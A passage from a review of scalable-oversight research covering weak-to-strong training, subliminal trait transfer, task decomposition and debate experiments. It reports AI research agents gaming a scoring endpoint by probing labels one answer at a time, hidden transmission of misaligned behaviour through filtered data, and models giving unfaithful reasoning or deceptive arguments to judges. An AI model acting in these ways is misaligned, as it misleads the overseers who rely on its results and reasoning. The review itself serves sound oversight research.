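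Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like one rated 1,500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1,500 doesn't play like one rated 2,000 who does. The stronger group's games did vary less, but they could measure this only in positions that came up more than 100 times. That leaves out most of the middle of the game, so the explanation is plausible but not proven. They also stress that the models removed errors, and that the results don't show a model finding ideas beyond those of its teachers.

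### Knowledge the teacher doesn't have

If a student gets a question right when all its teachers get it wrong, averaging can't explain it. The student must have learned something relevant beforehand. A large language model is trained on far more text than any of its teachers has read, and may be able to tell good code from bad before they teach it anything. The teacher's labels then only have to show which of its many abilities the teacher wants it to use. Researchers call this elicitation.

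In 2023, Burns and colleagues measured how far a student can surpass its teacher. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the most powerful took about ten million times as much computation as training the least powerful. The researchers scored each student by performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 100 per cent if the student does as well as the same model trained on correct answers.

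| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | A bonus for confidence, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some narrow gaps | Training a chain of models, each a bit larger than the last |
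| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the replies without the ratings, which added 10 to 20 points |

The confidence bonus rewards the student for giving confident answers, even when they differ from the teacher's. This works well if the student's own answers are good, but it could also entrench confident mistakes. On the language questions, the smaller students did slightly worse with the bonus than with plain training.

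The result on ChatGPT replies was the most worrying, because companies train their assistants on this kind of prediction. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

The large models had probably read people's answers to similar questions, so the researchers also ran a test without that advantage. They used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to teach models that had learned from unlabelled pictures. AlexNet was right 56.6 per cent of the time, and its best student reached 64.2 per cent. That student would have reached 74.9 per cent with correct labels, so it recovered about 42 per cent of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own potential. This is good evidence that elicitation doesn't depend on the student having read the answers.

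### The truth or the teacher's opinion

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 summaries and gets 100 of them wrong. The cloning loss is lower for a student that reproduces those 100 mistakes than for one that labels every summary correctly. The student will learn to label correctly only if the truth is easier to learn than the teacher's mistakes, or if training stops before it has learned the mistakes.

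Burns and colleagues found that students learned some of their teachers' mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher was right, but students often agreed with their teachers more than that. With a wide gap between teacher and student, accuracy on the ChatGPT task often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added about 5 points of PGR on that task and 15 on the language questions, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find the peak.

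Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but it may only mean that a small model's mistakes are hard for a large model to predict. Large models have had much more training in predicting people, so they may copy a human teacher's mistakes more easily.

The best evidence on this point is in the paper's appendix. The researchers gave students labels that were wrong in different ways:

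- **Predictable mistakes:** the teacher was a simple classifier that used only some of the information available to the student. The student could copy it easily and did little better.
- **Random mistakes:** the researchers flipped labels at random until they were only as accurate as the simple classifier's. The student became much more accurate than its labels.
- **Both:** the researchers added random mistakes to a simple classifier's labels. The student ended up about as good as the classifier had been before they added them, so it removed the random mistakes and kept the predictable ones.

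In another test, they made copying the teacher trivial by adding its opinion to every question ("I think this is correct. What do you think?"). Average PGR fell from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. With the confidence bonus, it fell from about 80 per cent to under 5 per cent. A real overseer's opinion won't usually be in the question, but a model that predicts people very well might be able to infer it.

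*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds, for a simple linear model, that the student can filter out the teacher's noise but fully copies the teacher's errors in whatever it learns. Anything the teacher cannot represent also limits the student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) adds that a less accurate teacher can be the better choice if the student cannot represent its errors and so filters them out.

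### Copying a stronger model's style

The elicitation explanation also predicts that imitation won't help much if the student lacks the knowledge, even with an excellent teacher. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, when they trained smaller models to imitate ChatGPT using conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' replies to 255 requests with ChatGPT's, and rated about 70 per cent of the best imitator's replies as equal or better.

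The imitators did much worse on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge:

| Score on Natural Questions | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before imitation | 17 | 20 |
| After imitating general conversations | 10 | 15 |
| After imitating 6,000 answers to similar questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The general conversations had made the students sound like ChatGPT without making them more knowledgeable. With more imitation data, the share of replies with an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student also used one 81 per cent of the time, up from 13. In one example, the student explained two machine-learning algorithms in the same confident format as ChatGPT but got them completely wrong.

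These models were small, and imitating a narrow skill did work. Gudibande and colleagues also found that the students learned from ChatGPT to avoid toxic language. A student that already has the ability may only need to learn how to behave, and imitation seems well suited to that. But imitating answers the student doesn't know can teach it to guess, and the crowd workers often didn't notice the wrong guesses.

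### Owls in the numbers

A student can also learn traits that no overseer can see in the teacher's data. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported this in 2025, and they call it subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

Researchers told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in the right format and trained a fresh copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student said "owl" more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the original model. Students trained on numbers from a model with no favourite animal showed no such change.

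Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which is known to make models behave badly in general. They then had this teacher write lists of numbers, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered lists gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10 per cent of neutral questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of well-behaved teachers. A student trained instead on the teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems gave such answers to about 8 per cent, even though the researchers had kept only correct solutions that looked harmless.

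The preference passed from teacher to student only when both started from the same model or closely matched ones. The numbers therefore probably didn't contain a hidden message about owls, since other models should have been able to pick that up too. Cloud and colleagues prove that if the two start out identical and the teacher takes one small training step, a student that imitates the teacher on any data will almost always move towards the teacher's new objective. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the two need the same internal links between a preference and small changes in their output, so that learning those changes also leads the student to the preference.

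Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied models whose weights are public. The effect appeared only with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights while the original model stays frozen. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves named the wolf 50 per cent of the time when given the same instructions as in training, and 13 per cent of the time without them. The untrained model named it 9 per cent of the time.

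Nief and colleagues could not examine the GPT models in the same way because OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works. Their results don't contradict the theorem, which doesn't predict how large the effect will be after thousands of training steps. Subliminal learning is probably real but erratic.

One of the main safety arguments for imitation is that an overseer can read the demonstrations and remove the bad ones. This argument holds for human teachers, because they share no weights with the student. It is weaker when a model learns from an earlier version of itself, as in iterated amplification.

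### Weak-to-strong training in 2026

Research since 2023 has improved the methods without removing the basic limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student can beat its teacher by at least the amount they disagree, but warns that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) presents a method for learning which of the teacher's labels to trust. It reports that students still fall short of models trained on correct answers, and that confidently wrong labels do great damage when the test questions differ from the training questions.

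*Allspark* (2026) describes several recent methods that transfer the change training made to a weak teacher, rather than copying the teacher's answers. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and trains a larger model to make a similar change to its own behaviour. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the larger model's score rose from 38.9 to 56.5, above the small model's 51.8. Copying the small model directly gave 54.4. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions, direct copying lowered the larger model's score from 26.3 to 25.9, while the new method raised it to 27.0.

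The student clearly surpassed its teacher here, on a subject that wasn't part of the training. But the small model had first learned mathematics from a reward, which required a way to mark its answers. That first step isn't available for work that nobody can mark.

The nine AI agents in the study by Wen and colleagues, all copies of Claude, had the same advantage. They reached their PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences by finding better ways to train a model with 4 billion parameters on labels from a model with half a billion. Two of their methods were forms of elicitation. One kept only the half of the examples where the teacher's label best fit the student's own way of grouping them. The other estimated how likely each label was to be wrong and combined it with the student's own prediction.

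The methods transferred better to mathematics than to computer code. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Its code score was about twice that of the human researchers' best method. Another strong method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this failure to the method's reliance on the student's own untrained judgement, which was much poorer on code.

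A similar problem arose in the production-scale test on Claude Sonnet 4. The method that estimated label errors had scored 0.78 in the original search, but here its gain was negligible. The large model's untrained preferences between two replies were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. The team tried only one simple way of asking for those preferences, so a better one might work.

The 0.97 should also be read with some caution because the agents could submit answers for scoring without limit. Some tried many random starting points and kept the best, and some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found. The scores on mathematics and code are more informative because the agents had not developed the methods on those tasks. Even so, someone overseeing superhuman work would have no such score to guide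 the search for methods.

In a later study, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 design safety training for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 approaches in 60 hours and closed 65 per cent of the distance to a perfect score on a set of safety tests. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72 per cent. In separate experiments on smaller models, the methods that Claude found worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used to develop them.

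This shows that a weaker model can find useful training for a stronger one, but the weaker model wasn't the teacher. The rules forbade Claude from training the other model to copy Claude's own good behaviour, and Claude learned what worked from the tests. The researchers didn't check whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

### A test with human mistakes

Fairly consistent evidence shows that students can avoid their teachers' mistakes when those mistakes are random or differ between teachers, and can sometimes correct a teacher by using what they already know. But they tend to learn predictable mistakes that all the teachers share. People make many such mistakes, and collecting more labels from the same kind of people won't remove them.

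It is still unclear whether a very capable student would copy these human mistakes or avoid them. Most of the experiments used small models as teachers, which don't make the same mistakes as people. Burns and colleagues suggest having children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest models. They also suggest testing whether a reward model trained on weak labels still works when another system trains against it.

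A more decisive experiment would need a student that is better than people at a task and can also predict their answers. Chess would suit this, because researchers could take a program that became superhuman by playing against itself and train it further on millions of human games until it could predict amateurs' moves and misjudgements. Amateurs would then label positions as winning or losing, and the program would learn from their labels. A second copy would learn from labels with the same number of mistakes, placed at random. The researchers would have to fix the training method and the stopping point before looking at the correct answers.

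Overall accuracy would matter less than accuracy on the positions that nearly all the amateurs misjudge in the same way. If the first copy got most of those right, mistakes shared by the teachers would not have to limit the student, at least in chess. Researchers could then use that copy to reward another program and check whether the copy still rated winning positions above ones that only look winning to amateurs. If the first copy got most of them wrong and the second got them right, the amateurs' predictable mistakes would be the cause, and the overseer would need help to produce better labels.

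## Can hard tasks be divided into parts that a limited overseer can check?

Iterated amplification assumes that people can split hard questions into parts and combine the answers. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, spent several years testing this assumption, which it called factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the hypothesis that many workers can solve a difficult problem through small contributions, even if none of them understands the whole problem.

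Suppose you have 15 minutes to answer a question about a field of physics you have never heard of. You would probably fail. Now suppose you can give up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also get 15 minutes each but work so fast that you see their answers at once. If each copy has 100 assistants too, 10,101 people contribute about 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. According to the hypothesis, their combined work can replace that of one person who studies the subject for a year.

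That claim is about solving problems. Oversight depends on a different claim, that a person who sees only the parts can tell when something is wrong. Either could be true without the other. A million workers could reach the right answer through steps that nobody has time to check, and *AGISF Week 4* points out that dividing a task could help people verify a system's work even if the first claim is false.

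### From the moon landing to relay programming

The best reason to believe the hypothesis is that institutions divide up work every day, and this has let people do things no individual could, such as go to the moon. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, cite an estimate that about a billion people contribute to making an iPhone. But Goldhaber and Evans note in *solving math problems by relay* that people who work together usually know what the team is trying to do. Under the hypothesis, someone could solve part of a physics problem without knowing that it was about physics.

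Some problems may require one person to keep the whole problem in mind. *AGISF Week 4* gives the example of a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a large group of amateurs who had help from grandmasters. But the amateurs all faced the same board, so the game tested pooling opinions more than splitting work. Other tasks are serial, because each step needs the result of the last. Workers can take turns on these, but each has to understand the previous worker's work.

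In theory, any problem that a computer can solve can be split into parts. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, proved this for a language model that can call fresh copies of itself. Suppose a program is running on a simple computer. To find out what is in one memory cell at a given step, a copy calls others to find out what was in the nearby cells one step earlier. Besides the original question, each copy needs to keep track of little more than the step and the cell, which take about 20 binary digits each for a million steps. However, the chain of calls can be as long as the computation, and copies may repeat each other's work. The proof also starts from a program that already solves the problem, and it lets every copy read the entire input, which for the overseer with ten minutes and a novel would mean reading the entire book.

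Goldhaber and Evans describe an early test with people. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles that needed both insight and working code. Each player had ten minutes with the notes and code so far, then handed over to someone who had not seen the work. They started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. But 48 hours over 40 problems averages only 72 minutes each, and the test included no rigorous comparison with people working alone, so the result is weak evidence about whether the relay could have worked with more time or practice.

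Players found it hard to take over each other's work. One recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain had 41 players and still failed, probably in part because of one wrong line of code. Everyone who took over could read that line, but ten minutes was too short to understand the problem and the program well enough to see the mistake.

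### A million moves without a mistake

Errors accumulate when a task has many steps. If each of 1,000 steps is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of a flawless run is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. Over a million steps it is practically zero.

Small steps make it cheap to have several copies of a model do each one and take a vote. Meyerson and colleagues keep collecting answers until one of them is $k$ votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, the votes are independent, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer. The right answer then wins with probability:

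$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

For votes that are right 99.9 per cent of the time, this gives:

| Lead required | Errors per step | Chance of a flawless 1,000 steps | Chance of a flawless 1,048,575 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Practically 0 |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 99.9% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | Over 99.99% | 99.9% |

The longer task is the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. When the leading models of 2025 attempted the whole puzzle in a single attempt, they usually failed with more than five or six discs. Meyerson and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and asked each copy for only one move. Each copy received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system accepted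 a move once it led by three votes, and it made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

As with a group of teachers, voting fails when the copies share a mistake. Suppose that on one step the model gives the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and the right answer 40 per cent of the time. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes lowers the chance of choosing the right one to 23 per cent, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to less than 2 per cent. The whole run is no more likely to be right than its least reliable step.

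Meyerson and colleagues saw signs that errors were not independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong much more often when the researchers accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers removed some of the shared errors, although one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

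The puzzle also suits voting unusually well. Each step has one correct answer, which every copy can state in the same way, whereas two good summaries of a chapter will almost never match. The researchers supplied the strategy themselves, and if it had been wrong, the copies would have failed even if they followed it perfectly. In early experiments on multiplying long numbers, models also proposed and voted on ways to split the problem, and Meyerson and colleagues call the results promising.

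Yang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to split up logic puzzles on its own, trying one assumption at a time and passing what remained to a fresh copy of itself. It was right on 64 per cent of puzzles harder than any in its training, while much larger models without this training scored between 46 and 53 per cent, about the same as guessing. Each copy still saw the original puzzle. In a fairer comparison, they trained three small models on the same searches through positions in Go on a four-by-four board. On searches longer than those in training, the model that called copies of itself reproduced the full search 38.5 per cent of the time, against 1.0 per cent for ordinary chain-of-thought and 5.6 per cent for a model that could erase its earlier working. In both experiments, the training examples showed the models how to split the problem.

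Splitting can also help with texts that are too long for a model to read reliably. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a method that keeps the text outside the model and lets the model split it with code and call itself on the pieces. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini used this way beat ordinary GPT-5 on difficult tests with long inputs, at a lower cost per question.

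There is therefore good evidence that splitting helps models solve some tasks, at least where someone knows how to split them. This doesn't show that a person could check the result. The Towers of Hanoi solution has about a million moves, so checking it at one second per move would take 12 days without a break. An overseer could check 1,000 moves at random instead. If one move in 1,000 were wrong, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one error. If only one move in the whole solution were wrong, the chance would be 0.1 per cent.

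### Judging a film review one step at a time

In 2019, Ought moved from having people solve problems in pieces to having them check experts' work in pieces. In the experiment Ought (2020) describes, an expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of quotations and smaller claims, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

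Ought collected 2,722 judgments, with at least four judges on each step:

| What the judges could use | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55 |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65 |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69 |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51 per cent. Ought also chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the results, to let few false claims through. Two other settings gave accuracies of 55 and 59 per cent. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and the gap between the last two rows is too small to show that splitting the argument further helped.

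In one setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message was spreading despite a ban in China. The reviewer did welcome the film's spread, but for its artistic view of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and no quotation could show what the reviewer had left out. In another case, a review called some activists "kids" and "brats", so judges believed they were in high school. The evidence that they were adults was scattered across the review, and quotations were limited to 200 characters.

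Ought suggested letting the second expert explain an objection in words, which would bring the method closer to debate. Ought also hoped to show that accuracy rises as arguments get deeper. In a comment on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Wei Dai said the results were not very conclusive and asked whether there would be more. The later resources Ought lists for the project are a software library and a tutorial, both from 2022.

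### When nobody checks the book

Wu and colleagues used task decomposition to train a model to summarise books that its overseers had not read. A program cut each book into sections, and the model summarised the sections and then its own summaries, level by level. They also gave the model earlier summaries from the same level to help it follow the story. At each level, people wrote example summaries and compared the model's outputs, reading only the text to be summarised at that step.

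The researchers tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too new to be in the training data. Two people read each book and rated the summaries out of seven. More than 15 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 5 and more than 5 per cent got a 6. Human-written summaries sometimes got these scores too, but on average they were much better than the model's. The largest model trained on comparisons clearly beat one that had only imitated written examples, although it also had more training data. This is fairly good evidence that people can provide a useful training signal for a book they haven't read.

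The book-summarising results are weaker evidence that limited overseers can catch errors. Summaries of whole books got lower ratings than summaries at any single level, because mistakes accumulated from one level to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, but the model saw too little of the chapter and described a proposal of marriage. A person judging the next level up would see the proposal in the text to be summarised and have no reason to object. Keeping the intermediate summaries does allow a suspicious overseer to trace such a claim back to the original passage.

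The book's overall narrative is harder to recover, and many of the summaries read like a list of events. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds up through small details, none important enough to appear in a chapter summary. In theory, more training at the top level could help, but they found this difficult in practice.

### Reasoning that an overseer can follow

In a tutorial, Ought contrasts supervising a system's final results with supervising its reasoning one step at a time. Supervising the reasoning works only if the steps shown are the ones that led to the answer. A model may write out plausible reasoning after reaching its answer some other way.

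In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether splitting questions reduces this problem. They gave a model from the Claude 1.3 family 1,200 multiple-choice questions and compared three methods. In the first, the model used ordinary chain-of-thought. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them all in one text. In the third, it also wrote subquestions, but answered each in a fresh context without the original question.

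| | Chain-of-thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions answered separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Planting a mistake in chain-of-thought reasoning usually didn't change the answer, so an overseer would have learned little by checking that reasoning. Answering the subquestions separately made the answer depend more on the steps and limited the influence of the user's suggestion. Some of that influence remained, which may be because the final step still included the original question.

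Answering the subquestions separately lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain-of-thought. A model that saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning scored 79.7 per cent, so separate answers kept only a third of the gain from chain-of-thought. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own, much as relay players left unclear notes. The study covered one model, and nobody tested whether people caught more errors when the reasoning was split. Reasoning is worth checking when it determines the answer, but any mistake the overseer misses is then more likely to affect the answer.

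The Go experiment also shows that a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When Yang and colleagues checked only whether each model named the right winner, chain-of-thought scored 96.9 per cent and the model that called copies of itself scored 99.2. They then used a program to replay the reasoning and reject any illegal move or false intermediate result. Chain-of-thought fell to 81.6 per cent and the other model only to 96.9. Such checks are easy on a small board, but the same gap could exist on tasks where no program can check the reasoning.

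Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They trained models on the same solutions but varied how much of the earlier working was visible. With enough data, the models that saw everything caught up with the others on problems like those in training, but their performance collapsed on longer problems. A model that sees all the working can learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier number that happened to match the final answer in training. An overseer can look for such shortcuts by giving the model an isolated subproblem.

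### Right parts, wrong whole

All of these experiments used questions whose answers people or programs could identify. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a harder case, in which AI systems do the research needed to judge whether the next system is safe. Someone can split that judgement into questions about individual experiments, but experts may disagree about how much each experiment shows. Splitting still helps if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how often they are in this kind of research.

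Combining the answers is also difficult. Suppose an overseer starts with even odds that a system is safe, and ten studies each double the odds. The odds become 1,024 to 1 if the studies are independent, but only 2 to 1 if all ten rest on the same assumption and amount to one study. An overseer who wrongly treats them as independent could check every study, find no mistakes and still be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

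Two recent proposals try to solve parts of this problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the supervision by expertise but leaves the task whole. A specialist who can't identify the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol in which a person accepts a claim only after it passes a series of checks. Each check must have a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through, and the limit must hold whatever the model has said before. If each check lets through at most half of false claims, a false claim has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten. Checks with such a guarantee are hard to find for work that calls for judgement.

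### Planting errors to see who finds them

A good test would measure solving and checking separately. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's training data ended, so the answer is known but the model hasn't seen it. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a body of research while another tries to find them with AI's help.

These ideas could be combined in an experiment with non-experts. One group would study the whole problem and another would see only the parts, with the same total hours and the same AI assistance. Both groups would try to solve some problems and to find planted errors in solutions to others. Some errors would be inside a single part, and others would be in the split itself, such as a missing question or two pieces of evidence with the same hidden source. The researchers would decide in advance how to combine judgments,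 which Ought did not do, and would repeat the test with finer splits.

If the people who saw only the parts found as many errors as the other group, both inside the parts and in the split itself, and finer splits helped them find more, a limited overseer could rely on splitting to check even problems that splitting doesn't help to solve. If they found the errors inside the parts but missed the ones in the split, the overseer would also need someone who knows the whole problem and has a reason to point out what is missing, such as the opponent in a debate.

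## Does an argument between rivals help a weaker judge find the truth?

An opponent in a debate has a reason to point out what the other side left out, but the judge still has to recognise who is right. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether debate helps weaker judges, using human debaters and models prompted to debate but not trained to win. The results conflict, and they depend heavily on what the judge lacked and what the researchers compared debate with.

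### A judge who has not read the story

The first experiments used QuALITY, the set of questions about 5,000-word stories. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid freelance writers to argue for either the right answer or a wrong one. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short passages from the story. Then 194 crowd workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story plus the passages both writers had picked, so the rivals' choice of evidence was useful, as it was in the game with handwritten digits. Adding the written arguments to the passages did not help.

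The two writers had argued independently, so neither had responded to the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same lead authors, added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges were right 74.8 per cent of the time with the story and the passages, 72.8 per cent with the arguments, and 72.2 per cent after the counter-arguments. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they show no sign of a benefit.

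In both of those studies the judges could look at the story, so they relied less on the debaters. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* hid the story from the judge, who saw only what the debaters wrote and the quotations they chose. Software marked the quotations as genuine, and they could reveal about 1.8 per cent of an average story in each round. Most of the participants were competitive debaters at New York University.

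The judge could ask for more rounds, but at a cost. If $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge continued the debate, the judge's score was:

$$\text{score} = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

For a judge who would otherwise stop at 80 per cent, another round was worth having only if it raised that figure to about 83 per cent.

For comparison, the researchers introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The expert has to defend the wrong answer half the time. This imitates the worst case of training on human ratings, where the rater cannot tell true answers from false ones and the model learns only to sound right.

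Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the difference in accuracy disappeared. The researchers thought this might be because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed a useful argument or quotation. In 52 per cent of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the evidence. More skilled debaters and consultants would make the first problem less common and the second more common. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates.

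*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether better debaters help the judge. The researchers had one model write up to 16 versions of each argument and another pick the most persuasive, rather than training the debaters. The judges again could not see the story.

| Accuracy (%) | Model as judge | Person as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
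| Question alone | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| With the full story | 93 | 89 (earlier study) |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, because the extra persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. In a consultancy, it helped the dishonest consultant more, so the judges became less accurate. The human judges were at least 75 per cent confident on 65 per cent of questions, and they answered 94 per cent of those correctly. Letting them question the debaters made no difference.

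This is encouraging for an overseer who has only ten minutes to spend on a novel, as long as software can check the quotations, as Khan and colleagues point out. Their judges did not have the text, and the debaters could show them the relevant parts. It is much less clear how a debater could help a judge who has all the evidence but does not understand it.

### A judge who lacks the ability

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the same model and three weaker ones judged.

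Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of question. When the article was hidden, debate also beat having the judge guess without help, except for the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. But giving the judge the article worked better than any debate.

On text questions with nothing hidden, debate had little or no advantage over asking the judge for an answer directly:

- GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate.
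- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference.
- Gemma 7B did worse, probably because it was too weak to make use of the arguments.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse. As the same model as the debaters, it had little to learn from them.

Longer debates did not help, and asking the judge to reason step by step before deciding made no difference or made things worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is training, which gives models a lot of practice at answering questions and very little at judging debates.

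### What debate has to beat

Whether debate helps in these studies depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a judge believes everything a consultant says. If the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, the judge is right 50 per cent of the time. If the consultant can choose which answer to defend and picks the correct one 84 per cent of the time, the judge is right 84 per cent of the time. A judge watching a debate could easily be right more often than in the first case but less often than in the second.

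The 84 per cent is Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on the text questions with nothing hidden. Kenton and colleagues use "open consultancy" for the version in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI assistants. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes, someone reviewing a single model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy, but the published results in favour of debate mostly come from comparisons with consultants who had to lie half the time. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment also talked to a single assistant that nobody had told to lie, and they gained about 18 percentage points on exam questions.

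However, accuracy can make a gullible judge look better than it is. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 84 right. A judge who accepts every answer is right 84 times but approves all 16 mistakes. A second judge accepts 76 of the 84 right answers and rejects 8 of the 16 wrong ones. That judge is also right 84 times, but approves only 8 mistakes. If the verdicts are used as a training signal, the second judge is much safer.

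Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater chooses an answer and the other opposes it. Judges did slightly worse with debate when the first debater chose correctly, but much better when it chose wrongly. This is probably the best evidence for debate in their study.

In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge hears both sides and the two sides answer each other. Double consultancy separates these effects by showing the judge an independent argument for each side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used trained debaters and found that judges got 56.7 per cent of the harder questions right with one consultant, 62.0 per cent with two and 65.7 per cent after a debate. Hearing both sides accounted for more than half of debate's lead over a single consultant on these questions,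 and nearly all of it on the easier ones.

### When a critic helps

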